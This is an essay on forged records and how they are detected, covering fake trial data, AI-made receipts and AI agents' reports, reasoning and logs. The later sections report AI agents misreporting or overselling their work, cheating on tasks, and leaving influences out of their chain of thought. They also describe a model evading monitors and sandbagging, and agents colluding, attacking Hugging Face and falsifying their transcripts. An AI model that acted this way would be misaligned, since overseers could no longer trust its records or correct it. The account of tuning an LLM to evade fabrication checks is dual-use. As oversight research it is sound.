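When forging becomes almost free, the client has to detect 18% of forgeries instead of 11%, or keep detection at 11% and raise the penalty to about £758. The effect of cheaper forgery is limited because a forger never saves more than the £100 the honest test would have cost. Removing the penalty would raise the required detection rate much more.

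False alarms weaken deterrence. If the client treats a fraction $a$ of honest reports as forgeries, forging is more profitable than honest work when $f + (q-a)(R+S) < h$. If a client catches half of all forgeries but punishes 45% of honest laboratories, $q-a$ is only 0.05, which is too small to deter forgery in any row of the table.

The model leaves out conscience, and many people wouldn't forge a report even if it paid. It also treats each report as a single choice. Somebody who can make a forgery for £1 and faces no penalty can send out a hundred and profit even if only one gets through.

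### Designing checks that people will try to cheat

Economists have studied parts of this problem separately. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered what to do when checking is expensive. For example, a lender can't see how much a shop has earned without an audit. If the repayment depended only on what the shopkeeper reported, he would always report a bad year. The best fixed rule is to demand the same repayment every year and audit the shop only if the shopkeeper claims he can't pay, which resembles an ordinary loan with a bankruptcy procedure. Townsend also showed that auditing at random can work better than a fixed rule. But his model assumes that an audit always reveals the shop's true earnings, so it doesn't cover a shopkeeper who deceives the auditor with a forged invoice.

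Lacker and Weinberg (1989), in *Optimal Contracts under Costly State Falsification*, studied contracts in which a borrower can falsify his reported income at a cost. For a broad class of such costs, under the best contract that gives him no reason to lie, the borrower pays a fixed amount when his income is low. Above that level of income, his payment rises by less than a pound for each extra pound he earns. For instance, if hiding a pound costs a shopkeeper 30p, he gains nothing by hiding it from a lender who would take only 25p. Preventing all lies is not always worthwhile, however, so the best contract overall may allow some.

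Regulators have a harder problem when they have to pass or fail something. Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022), in *Test Design under Falsification*, use the example of carmakers that installed *defeat devices*, software that cut a car's emissions only during official tests. Suppose the legal limit is 100 units, approval is worth £20 million to a carmaker, and faking each unit of reduction costs £1 million. The regulator can set the pass mark at 80. Faking a pass for a car that emits 105 would cost £25 million, so its maker doesn't try. Faking a pass for a legal car that emits 95 costs £15 million, so its maker does it. Every legal car then passes and every illegal one fails, but makers of legal cars that emit more than 80 have to cheat.

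If faking costs only £100,000 a unit, even a pass mark of zero isn't strict enough, because the maker of a car that emits 101 could fake the whole amount for £10.1 million. To pass every legal car and remove the reason for cheating, a regulator would have to approve that car about half the time even when its maker didn't fake the result. If faking is free, the regulator can't learn anything useful from the test result alone and needs a way to detect faking.

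Repeating a test doesn't remove the problem of cheating. *Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) studies an employer who can keep testing a worker on probation, and finds that the need to deter cheating limits how intensively she can test. She either takes a loss by waiting or decides at once and risks a mistake. These mathematical results assume that people calculate perfectly, so they are better at showing which safeguards depend on forgery being difficult than at predicting how many people will cheat.

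### Was forgery expensive before?

One worry about using older institutions as models for checking AI is that they developed when false records were expensive to make. The forms of record described so far differ a good deal in this respect:

| Record | What makes a false one expensive | Where forgery was cheap anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Ledger | Accomplices among the other clerks | Senior executives could order a false entry |
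| Bank confirmation | The bank keeps its own records | A company that controls the post needs only a scanner |
| Engineering drawing | An inspector can measure the finished part | An engineer can sign without doing the calculations |
| Laboratory notebook | Ink, handwriting, numbered pages and a witness make later changes difficult | The researcher can write a false figure the first time |
| Replication package | The data have to produce every published number | One person can invent a whole dataset |
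| Audited accounts | The auditor may ask for the papers behind any entry, or count the stock | Small false invoices may escape the sample |
| Clinical trial data | Monitors can check that patients exist and have consented | A doctor can put a false reading in the medical record |
| Forensic report | A second laboratory can test the evidence again | An analyst can delete data from the file |

McKesson & Robbins is the best example of a forgery that took a lot of work, because it involved four brothers and seven dummy firms. The PFGBest fraud took one man with a scanner, and one graduate student seems to have forged the survey data behind Michael LaCour's paper. Asking the bank about PFGBest's records, or the survey company about LaCour's data, could expose the forgery, however little work it took.

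Forgery therefore already took little effort in many of these cases, and records held by somebody else were the better protection. They worked slowly, though, because people often didn't ask for them. Time used to limit how much a forger could produce, because each document had to be altered by hand. Each one was also another chance to make a mistake.

Software might also replace some accomplices. It can write letters from seven dummy suppliers, each in a different style, but somebody still has to register the firms and open their bank accounts. Software also can't change physical facts, such as the strength of a steel part or the amount of stock in a warehouse.

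### Tests for invented data

Invented data may vary too little, use some final digits more than others, or include an average that no set of real answers could produce. *The GRIM test* (Brown and Heathers, 2016) introduces a simple check for impossible averages. In its made-up example, 28 students rate their belief that pigs can fly with a whole number from 1 to 7, and a paper reports an average of 5.19, which no 28 whole numbers can produce.

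The 28 answers must add up to a whole number. Multiplying 28 by 5.19 gives 145.32, so the total should be 145 or 146:

$$\frac{145}{28} \approx 5.18 \qquad \frac{146}{28} \approx 5.21$$

The average of 28 whole-number answers can round to 5.18 or 5.21 but not to 5.19, so a reported average of 5.19 looks impossible. But if one student left the question blank and the paper doesn't mention it, the remaining 27 answers could add up to 140, and 140/27 rounds to 5.19. An honest paper would then fail the test.

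Some made-up averages also pass the test by chance. With 28 people, only 28 of the 100 possible pairs of digits after the decimal point can occur, so an average made up at random has about a 28% chance of passing. With 75 people the chance is 75%, and with 100 or more the test can't catch a made-up average given to two decimal places. Questionnaires that average several answers per person reach that limit with fewer people.

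Brown and Heathers looked at 260 recent psychology articles and found 71 they could test. Of those 71, 36 had at least one impossible average, and 16 had several. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received nine datasets, all of which confirmed at least one reporting error. This is good evidence that the test finds mistakes, but it doesn't show how many were deliberate.

Honest mistakes can outnumber frauds among the papers that fail the test. Suppose 1,000 papers each report one average from 28 people, and ten of the averages are invented. The test should catch about seven of the ten. If 5% of the honest papers fail because of typing errors or unreported missing answers, that adds about 50 false alarms, so only about one in eight of the papers that fail is fraudulent.

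The British anaesthetist John Carlisle tested clinical trials in another way. When researchers assign patients to two treatments at random, the groups should differ slightly in traits such as age and weight before treatment starts. Someone who invents the patients may make the groups too similar. Carlisle checked 5,087 trials from eight journals for differences that were too small or too large, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal. Retraction Watch (2017) reported that his method flagged 98 of the trials, including 16 that journals had already retracted. The method couldn't distinguish misconduct from sloppiness.

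StatsChat's *Fraud or typos?* (2017) objected to news coverage that assumed fraud, because misusing the term "standard deviation" can produce the same anomalies. Suppose two groups of 100 patients have average blood pressures of 142 and 144, with a standard deviation of 15. The standard error of each average is 1.5, so a gap of 2 is unremarkable. If the researchers print 1.5 but label it "standard deviation", the gap looks more than nine times as large as chance would usually produce. Even so, Scientific American's *How a Data Detective Exposed Suspicious Medical Trials* reports that, of 90 suspect trials, journals later retracted at least ten and corrected six.

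Carlisle found far more false data when he could see each patient's data. His 2020 paper, *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia*, describes trials submitted to a journal he helped to edit. He judged that 44% of the 153 trials with individual data contained false data, according to *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine*, a 2026 review. These were one editor's judgements about one journal's submissions, so the figure isn't an estimate for medicine as a whole. But a table of averages hides the copied rows and repeated patterns that a reader can see in a spreadsheet.

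A forger who knows about these tests can prepare for them. If he invents 28 individual answers and lets a computer average them, the average will always pass the GRIM test. Making individual answers look realistic used to be tedious, but generative AI has made it much easier.

### Fabricated patients

In 2023 Andrea Taloni and two other Italian eye researchers had GPT-4 invent a dataset comparing two cornea operations. The false data favoured one operation, although a real trial with 77 participants had found similar results for both up to two years after surgery. According to Pesquisa FAPESP, the researchers wanted to show that the model could produce convincing but unsupported results in minutes. *Nature* asked the biostatistician Jack Wilkinson and his colleague Zewen Lu to examine the data, and they found inconsistencies only after a thorough check.

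Wjst, who obtained the dataset and later worked with the Italian team, argues in *Can ChatGPT generate a RCT dataset that isn’t recognized by forensic experts?* that a credible fake is much harder to make than news reports had suggested. Superficial plausibility is indeed a low standard. The forgery was quick to make, but an expert who examined it properly could tell it was fake.

A second experiment tested what happens when the forger learns from the expert. In *Exploring Detection Methods for Synthetic Medical Datasets Created With a Large Language Model*, Taloni, Coco and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to invent 12 datasets for three fictional eye studies. They then looked for signs of fabrication, found some, and wrote detailed instructions for a customised version of the model to avoid them. That version produced 12 more datasets:

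| | First 12 datasets | 12 refined datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Tests that found a sign of fabrication | 103 of 304 (34%) | 14 of 304 (4.6%) |

The first datasets had patients whose names didn't match their sex, clinic visits at weekends and wrongly calculated ages. Measurements that should have been related, such as two tests of the same eye, were often almost uncorrelated. Four of the 12 refined datasets passed as authentic. If all 304 checks had used the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, authentic data would have failed about 15 by chance, so a failure rate of 4.6% gives an examiner little evidence of forgery.

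This was close to the worst case for detection, because the same researchers designed the forgeries and the checks. An ordinary cheat might not know which flaws to remove. But the researchers made the data in November 2024, and models have improved a great deal since. They also examined only the data files, whereas a journal that asked the hospital for the patients' records would have found that the patients did not exist.

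### Fake receipts and references

The most detailed figures on forgery outside the laboratory concern expense claims. AppZen, which sells software for checking them, found no AI-made receipts among the fakes it caught in March 2025. By September, AI-made receipts were about 14% of the fakes, according to ICAEW (2025), a professional body for accountants. PYMNTS's *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) reports that the share had reached 70.8% by mid-May 2026. In the data behind that figure, 745 employees at 174 companies submitted 1,471 AI-made receipts, claiming $148,143 in total.

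The headline overstates this, because the 71% is a share of the fake receipts AppZen caught, not of all expense fraud. A rising share could also mean that people who used to download receipt templates have switched to AI. AppZen's co-founder said in Treasury News Network's *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI* that fakes were still an extremely small percentage of all receipts.

AI-made receipts averaged about $100, compared with $182 for fakes made from templates. Many companies approve small claims automatically, and AppZen's co-founder thinks employees choose the amounts with this in mind. One employee submitted 45 fake receipts averaging just under $50. Editing that many by hand would have taken a lot of work for about $50 each, but an image generator can make a receipt with creases and a matching timestamp in under a minute.

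Emburse's *Four in Ten U.S. Employees Have Used AI to Generate Fake Expense* (2026) suggests that the practice is common. Emburse, another seller of expense software, commissioned a survey of 2,000 workers in the US and UK. The headline 40% of US employees apparently includes 6% who used AI to recreate a lost receipt, which need not be theft, while 19% invented a purchase. Even 19% is hard to reconcile with AppZen's figures, which work out at about four employees per company. Either nearly all the fakes escape detection or the survey greatly overstates the problem. Both companies benefit if employers are worried.

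The threat of losing a job should deter someone from stealing $100, provided the employer acts on what it finds. If dismissal costs an employee $20,000, a 0.5% chance of it is enough to make the theft unprofitable. But at one very large company, 41% of the people caught with fake receipts were repeat offenders, which suggests that many didn't expect serious consequences.

False references are just as easy to make but much easier to catch. Language models sometimes invent articles, and a writer who pastes them in unchecked has submitted a false record, perhaps without knowing it. *Influence of Topic Familiarity and Prompt Specificity on Citation Fabrication* describes how researchers checked every reference in six literature reviews by GPT-4o, first in Google Scholar, then in other databases, and finally in the journal issue where the article was supposed to be. They didn't need to understand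 an article to do this, but the search establishes only that the source exists. Someone still has to read it to see whether it supports the claim.

### Does cheaper detection make up for cheaper forgery?

AI also makes checking cheaper. SAP Concur, an expense software company, runs more than 80 million automated checks a month, and the payments company Ramp flagged over $1 million in fraudulent invoices within 90 days of introducing an AI tool. Suppose a company's staff used to examine one receipt in 20 and caught 80% of the fakes they looked at, or 4% of all fakes. Software that reads every receipt and catches only 50% of the fakes still catches more than enough in the first two rows of the laboratory example. A mediocre detector can therefore be a big improvement if nobody was checking most of the records before.

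Cheap forgery helps a forger more than the basic model suggests if he can run the same software before submitting. If the software catches half of all forgeries, he needs two attempts on average to get one that passes, and he submits only that one. If it catches 95%, he needs about 20. At £1 each, 20 attempts cost £20, still far below the £100 for honest work. At £40 each, they would cost £800, and he would be better off doing the honest work. These figures assume that each attempt has the same chance of passing. Taloni and colleagues checked their forgeries in a similar way when they examined their first datasets and removed the flaws.

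The company can keep its software private, though a determined forger may be able to buy a similar product. It can also make the software stricter, but then it will accuse more honest employees. *Artificial intelligence to enhance research integrity in evidence-based medicine* concludes that invented patient data can be statistically plausible and remain largely hidden from algorithms. AppZen's software flagged 1,471 AI-made receipts, so PYMNTS can't be quite right in its stronger claim that the image of such a receipt contains nothing to detect. That count includes only the fakes the software caught, so it can't show how many better ones were missed.

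An easy check for forgery is therefore most convincing when the forger can't keep revising the fake until it passes. Someone faking a restaurant receipt can do that with an image detector, but can't make a payment that never happened appear on the company's card statement.

### Records that are still expensive to forge

Card statements help verify expense receipts because the bank records each payment when it happens and keeps its own copy, which an employee doesn't change by forging a receipt. Phone companies, delivery firms and hospital registries hold similar records. The checker still has to get these records by a route the suspect doesn't control, because AI also makes bank statements easier to forge. A taxi ride paid for in cash may leave no record except the receipt, so an employer might limit cash claims instead of trying to authenticate each receipt.

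A laboratory balance can also hold a secret key in a protected chip and use it to digitally sign each weight and the time it was measured. Anyone with the matching public key can then check whether the figures have been changed. Better image or text generators don't help a forger do this, because he has to extract the key or persuade someone with access to misuse it.

A forger's easiest option may be to leave the record alone and change what the instrument measures. He can put a different tablet on the balance, and the signature on its weight will still be genuine. Defeat devices worked this way, since the laboratory correctly measured emissions from a car that emitted more on the road. Signed readings are therefore much stronger evidence when an independent person picks the sample, or when the laboratory keeps part of it for someone else to test.

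Depositing a record's hash with an outsider still prevents backdating, however easy it has become to rewrite records, but it doesn't protect against results that were false from the start.

These protections cost money, so they suit some records better than others. Retesting a tablet makes sense when a drug's approval depends on it, but few employers would telephone a restaurant about a $50 lunch. Virtual cards are cheaper for lunches, because the company gets a payment record for each purchase without relying on the employee. The record shows that a restaurant charged $50, but not that the other guest was a client.

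## Records that AI systems keep of their own work

A company asks an AI agent to find out overnight whether a new spam filter is better than its old one, which catches 900 of 1,000 test messages. The agent's test program crashes on 200 long messages, so the agent skips them and runs the new filter on the other 800. The filter catches 752 of those, or 94%. In the morning the manager reads that the new filter caught 94% of spam, compared with 90% for the old one. If the new filter would catch only half of the long messages, its rate on all 1,000 is 85.2%, and the company is about to switch to a worse filter.

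### One task in three records

The manager will probably read only the *report* the agent writes when it finishes. This is a self-reported record, like a chemist's notebook, and a false report takes no more effort to write than an honest one. Here the agent didn't even have to write anything false, because the new filter did catch 94% of the messages it was tested on.

The *chain of thought* is text in which the AI model reasons step by step while it works. It is therefore a contemporaneous record, but the model still writes it. It might include a remark that the long messages crash the program and can be left out. To keep this shortcut out of the record, the model has to take it without writing down the decision, or write down a misleading reason.

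The software that runs the agent keeps the *action log*. It passes the agent's commands to a computer and records each command, its output and usually the time. The log would contain the error messages, the changed program and 800 results instead of 1,000. The agent could write a program that just prints "94%", but the log would normally contain that program too.

| Record | Who writes it | When | What a false entry takes |
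|---|---|---|---|
| Report | The agent | At the end | Writing it, or leaving something out |
| Chain of thought | The agent | During the work | Acting without writing down the real reason |
| Action log | The surrounding software | At each action | Tampering with that software, or acting where it records nothing |

### Reports that oversell the work

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, described many misleading reports by AI agents in his April 2026 essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*. He asked one agent to set up some computers with an existing script. The script printed errors, but the agent told him the job was done. Another agent built a set of test questions that gave away part of the answer. When Greenblatt asked to see some of the data, it showed him a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, which it identified at once when he asked whether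 there were any problems.

Greenblatt tried to solve this with something like a professional's signature. The agent had to go through a checklist and could stop only after declaring that it had done so thoroughly, but it sometimes declared this when it hadn't.

The trouble was worst on hard tasks that no program could mark automatically. On some kinds of task, Greenblatt saw agents cheat well over half the time. But he had not seen one lie directly and with obvious intent, and an agent that had skipped part of the work usually admitted it if he asked. So if the manager thought to ask whether the agent had tested every message, she could learn a lot from the answer.

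Greenblatt's account is based mostly on his own use of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and partly on what other people told him. He gives agents unusually difficult tasks and leaves them to work alone for a long time, which he thinks makes these failures more common. He can't always tell whether an agent was covering up a problem or hadn't understood it. Anthropic has released newer models since, and he gave about a 70% chance that this behaviour would be greatly reduced within a year, though he was less hopeful about work that even human experts struggle to judge. His essay is a good guide to what agents leave out, but it can't establish how often they do so in ordinary use.

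The available measurements cover narrower questions. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported a test in which it removed the pictures from questions about pictures. Its older model o3 still answered confidently 87% of the time, and GPT-5 did so 9% of the time. Greenblatt reports that Anthropic's Mythos Preview tried to cheat about 20% of the time on impossible tasks, although its instructions clearly forbade this. On tasks of eight hours or more, METR found cheating in at least 16% of apparently successful runs, according to URIBurner's *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)*, an online summary of METR's work.

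None of these figures measures the share of reports that are false, because an agent may cheat and admit it, or do honest work and exaggerate the result. The tests with missing pictures and impossible tasks also make invented answers easy to catch, because the testers know there is no real answer, whereas the manager with the spam filters doesn't know the right answer.

### What the chain of thought leaves out

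Researchers can plant a hint in a question to test whether a model's reasoning discloses what influenced its answer. In a 2025 Anthropic study, *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Yanda Chen and co-authors asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured one answer. If a model switched to the hinted answer, it had probably used the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

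A model can copy a hinted answer without working anything out, so it has little need to write about the hint. Scott Emmons and co-authors at Google DeepMind found in the same year that models had much more trouble hiding what they were doing when a task was too hard to do without written reasoning. A chain of thought is therefore better evidence about an elaborate deception than about a simple omission, such as skipping 200 messages, which takes one line of code.

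Those models are old by now, and at least one newer model is harder to monitor. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) warned that the model's *monitorability* had fallen compared with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's longer safety document, quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*, uses this term to mean how far the model's chain of thought reveals its misbehaviour. The same document calls the fall a "substantial decrease", according to The Stack.

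Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include anything incriminating. When testers pushed it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test undetected, and could sometimes commit sabotage undetected. OpenAI points out that these results came largely from tests in which testers told the model to hide, and it found no sign that Astra was concealing messages inside ordinary-looking text.

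OpenAI says that Astra nevertheless behaves better than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's own coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. But if the flags depended partly on the chain of thought, some of the difference could be because Astra wrote less of its reasoning down. To find out, OpenAI would have to judge the same tasks from the models' actions alone.

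Astra uses a *looped Transformer*, a design that lets a model repeat some of its internal computation before it writes anything. Several AI safety experts told Fortune (2026) that they worried less about Astra itself than that other developers would copy and extend the technique until humans could no longer read a model's reasoning at all.

### Reconstructing the attack on Hugging Face

Investigators of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face had both logs and chains of thought to examine, but the agents had falsified some of the logs. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a program through one specified weakness. The test's designers estimate that this is impossible for 30–40% of the programs. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they found a way to leave one another messages on an internal server. About 1,200 agents used this message board, and about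 700 went on to attack Hugging Face.

Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and attributed it to an autonomous system of AI agents. According to OpenAI's August technical report, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face login credentials on 20 July among files their agents had stored with an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after the break-in. It had also found the name of OpenAI's server in its own investigation. Neither company had needed to rely on the other's records until then, so the match was strong evidence that they were investigating the same attack.

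According to a summary quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the attacking agents' actions. It recovered some of the agents' logs from an outside computer they had taken over and compared them with its own systems' logs. It inferred from the actions that the agents' goal was to steal the solutions to the test.

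Investigators with access to the agents' reasoning reached a somewhat different conclusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the six days that two METR staff members and Greenblatt spent at OpenAI. They had more than 70,000 messages and files from the message board, and about 1,300 transcripts that combined agents' actions with their chains of thought. Many agents already knew how to produce the secret code that would prove success. In their reasoning, they assumed that an automated scorer would read the transcripts and reject a code obtained in the wrong way. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

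The same assumption gave the agents a reason to falsify their transcripts, although as far as METR knows, the scorer did not read them. Some agents learned to replace part of the system that ran their commands, so that the transcript showed one command while the computer ran another. METR found false entries of this kind in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%. In one, the command should have printed "REAL" but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". All the cases METR found were small, obvious trials.

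The agents discussed the tampering openly in their chains of thought, apparently assuming that no scorer would look there. This helped the investigators find it. A model that left such plans out of its reasoning, as Astra sometimes can, would be harder to catch.

METR also had to find out how complete its transcripts were. It picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the action that produced each one, much as an auditor starts from delivery notes to look for missing invoices. It estimated that its transcripts came from the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. But parts of many transcripts were missing, often because an agent's computer had been reset, so they contained only a bit over 90% of the activity. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR estimated them and tested its method against 20 exact times that OpenAI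 retrieved.

METR doesn't know why a large share of the agents stopped at the same time early on 12 July, and it can't rule out subtler falsification that it missed. The agents had gained administrator rights over the system holding the message board by 19 July, a day before OpenAI copied the board, so they could have deleted messages before the copy was made, although METR thinks this unlikely. The investigators also had to leave most of the reading to AI agents that made mistakes.

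The scope that METR and OpenAI had agreed did not cover how training had produced this behaviour. According to The Decoder, METR thinks independent investigators should examine that too, but acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months.

Better logs alone would not have prevented the attack. On 27 June, a security alert led OpenAI staff to an earlier ExploitGym run in which agents were already using the server as a message board. The staff on call advised that nobody needed to stop the run. OpenAI now accepts that some early signals could have led to a faster response.

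### Complete work that experts rejected

If the manager had a complete action log, she could confirm which messages the agent had tested. She would still have to judge whether a test on 1,000 messages was a sensible way to choose a filter. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this kind of judgement in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

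Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, and extra computing power for experiments. It could search the web but couldn't look up the answer, because the researchers had not yet published their findings. The researchers then graded each agent's paper as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the researchers rejected both papers, giving them overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents started with sensible ideas, similar to the researchers' own, but dismissed them after testing them on small datasets that were hand-picked or artificially generated. They presented the negative results as substantial findings, although the experiments were too small to support them. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the money unspent.

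The agents had plenty of warning that the papers were weak. As instructed, they got reviews from other AI tools, and none of these reviews recommended acceptance over dozens of rounds of revision. The reviews raised many of the problems that the researchers later found. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the text, but they needed to redesign the experiments. Even someone who couldn't do the research could have learned from the review files that the papers weren't good enough.

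Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew they were reading an AI system's work. They may also have preferred their own approach to the question. But the scores were not close, and a second run on one of the questions, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, failed in much the same ways.

Kirgis and colleagues chose named graders because anonymous conference review is unreliable. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. An agent can also write papers so cheaply that its developer could submit dozens and announce only the ones that were accepted.

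### Records for a regulator

The European Union's AI Act requires some records for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, exam marking and policing. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025), in *Can AI be Auditable?*, identify Articles 11, 12 and 18 as the main record-keeping provisions. Article 11 requires technical documentation, Article 12 requires the system to log events automatically, and Article 18 requires the provider to keep the documentation. As adopted in 2024, the Act sets a minimum of ten years for the documentation but only six months for the logs.

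These duties don't apply yet. An amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, or to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). An agent that compares spam filters would not normally count as high-risk, so its owner can decide which records to keep. Verma and colleagues report that AI developers often regard documentation as slow and optional.

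Even a company that keeps logs may be unable to explain a particular decision. In *Effective AI Oversight Through Proof Drills*, published in The Regulatory Review, the technology manager Kostakis Bouzoukas imagines a firm that uses AI to sort customer complaints, including some about safety. An official asks why the firm gave one complaint a low priority. The firm can provide an ethics statement and a chart of who is responsible for what, but no record connecting that complaint to the system's output and any human review.

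Bouzoukas proposes a *proof drill*, in which a supervisor names one recent case and the company has to reconstruct it within a set time. The file should contain:

- the input, the system's output, the action taken and any human changes, all with times
- the version of the model, its instructions and important settings, and who approved changes to them
- the information that shaped the result, and where it came from
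- the person responsible, the checks made and any later changes to the system.

If the company can't produce the file, it has to fix the gap and take the test again, but the supervisor doesn't assume wrongdoing. For the spam filter, the file would include the log of the test run, and an official who had never built a filter could notice that the log had only 800 results.

Bouzoukas suggests 72 hours as a starting point for some kinds of work. That may be reasonable for finding old records, but it leaves time to fake them, since a language model can write a plausible log in minutes. The drill would be harder to cheat if the supervisor picked the case at random and the company had already given hashes of its logs to an outsider. Bouzoukas doesn't report any trials of the idea.

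A version number in the file also helps less if nobody can run that version any more. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI deactivated and encrypted the research model that had done most of the damage. This was a sensible precaution, but it meant METR could only read what the model had written, not test how it would behave if given the same task again.

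## AI systems as checkers of expert work

Investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so many transcripts that they left most of the reading to AI agents. AI agents could also lower the cost of other checks, such as reproducing published studies. *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) cites an average cost of $365 for reproducing one study at ten leading economics journals. In tests for *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), an AI agent attempted to reproduce 45 papers for $412, or about $9 each.

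At $9 a paper, a journal can use an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 to check everything it publishes, just as audit software checks every entry in a ledger. But the agent succeeded on only 51% of the papers. A cheap checker is useful only if it finds real faults and doesn't flag too many sound papers.

### Rerunning published research

The 45 papers came from CORE-Bench Hard, a test in which an agent gets a paper's code, data and README but no other instructions. The agent has to install the right software, run the code and answer questions about the output. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that by June 2026 one agent had completed all 39 tasks in a corrected version of the test, and several others had missed only one.

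Nadgir and colleagues went through the agents' logs and found that the original test needed correcting. Fifteen tasks contained errors, such as a wrong answer in the key. In 20 tasks, an agent could take a shortcut, for instance by reading the answer in an output file that the researchers had left in the package. A journal could make the same mistake if it asked an agent to reproduce a table but left that table in the folder.

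CORE-Bench uses only packages that somebody has already confirmed will run, so it shows that agents can get a sound package working, but not whether they notice a faulty one.

An editor also needs to know when the agent itself has failed. Nadgir and colleagues classified 56 failures. In 24, the agent ran out of time or gave up, which an editor would notice. In 18, it calculated the wrong thing, which could make a correct paper look wrong. In repeated runs, the agents were right 93% of the time but reported an average confidence of 32%, and their confidence could not be used to distinguish right answers from wrong ones any better than guessing.

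A model's score also depends on the software around it. GPT-5.4 scored 95% with one set of tools and 51% with another, so a journal has to test the whole system it plans to use.

Reproducing an entire study is still much harder. In *BixBench3* (2026), which tests agents on large computational biology tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 0.406. It lost marks on three tasks partly because it renamed columns, which the grading program then treated as missing. A human grader would probably have seen that the data were there. Without those tasks it scored 0.455, just behind GPT-5.6 Sol at 0.458.

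People can also use agents as assistants. In a small randomised experiment with 20 papers, Nadgir and colleagues found that working with an agent more than halved the time people needed to reproduce results. The true reduction may be larger, because a fifth of the people working alone hit the three-hour limit before they finished.

### Finding errors

The Institute for Replication ran a larger experiment in 2024. It randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams, which had seven hours to reproduce a published result, look for coding errors and suggest further tests. Some teams worked without AI, some could use ChatGPT as they liked, and some had to let ChatGPT lead, without reading the paper, code or data themselves.

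| | Human-only | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams that reproduced the result | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 | 0.74 | 0.23 |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 | 1.40 | 0.69 |

A major error was one that could affect the paper's claims. The differences in minor errors were not statistically significant. Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues found no evidence that teams using AI raised more false alarms, but many AI-led teams reported no errors at all, so AI-led teams had few chances to raise a false alarm.

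These teams used GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and newer agents' results on CORE-Bench have made the 37% out of date. The gap between the first two columns is harder to dismiss, because the AI-assisted teams could read everything the human-only teams could, yet found fewer than half as many major errors. They may have spent their time on the chatbot instead of the code, but the experiment wasn't designed to find out why. A better model might close the gap, or it might encourage people to read even less.

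Other researchers have had AI systems search papers for errors without human help. In 2025 Guijin Son and co-authors tested models on 83 papers with 91 known errors, all serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21% of the errors, and only 6% of its reports matched a known error. Some of its other reports may have described real errors that nobody had documented.

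Later that year, Federico Bianchi and co-authors ran a checker based on GPT-5 on papers from AI conferences. Experts examined 316 of the mistakes it reported and confirmed 263, or 83%. Most of these mistakes were minor, and the 83% doesn't measure how many mistakes the checker missed.

Even if 83% of its reports are correct, a checker that reads every paper will produce many false ones. If a conference accepts 5,000 papers and the checker reports five mistakes in each, about 4,200 of the 25,000 reports will be wrong. Sorting them is manageable if the conference sends each report to the paper's authors before publication, because a claim that equation 7 has the wrong sign takes a few minutes to settle. A claim that a study's whole approach is unsound is much harder to sort out.

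### Why a second model may miss the same faults

A journal worried about missed errors might ask a second model to check the first one's work. Suppose each model misses 10% of faults. If their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. In general, if each misses a fraction $m$ and their misses have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both miss}) = m^2 + \rho\, m(1-m)$$

The first term is the probability that both checkers would miss an error if their misses were independent. The second is the covariance of their misses, since a yes-or-no event with probability $m$ has variance $m(1-m)$.

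| Correlation | Faults both miss | Share of the first checker's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 81% |
| 0.5 | 5.5% | 45% |
| 1 | 10% | 0% |

For comparison, the wrong exclusions in the FBI's 2011 fingerprint study imply a correlation of about 0.11 between two human examiners.

AI models may share more of their mistakes. In 2025 Elliot Kim and co-authors compared the answers of more than 350 language models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. With four options, they would agree a third of the time if they picked their wrong answers at random. The more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when the models came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key may explain some of this, because good models that gave the same correct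 answer would all be marked wrong. Answering multiple-choice questions is also quite different from checking a paper, so a journal can't take a value of $\rho$ from these results.

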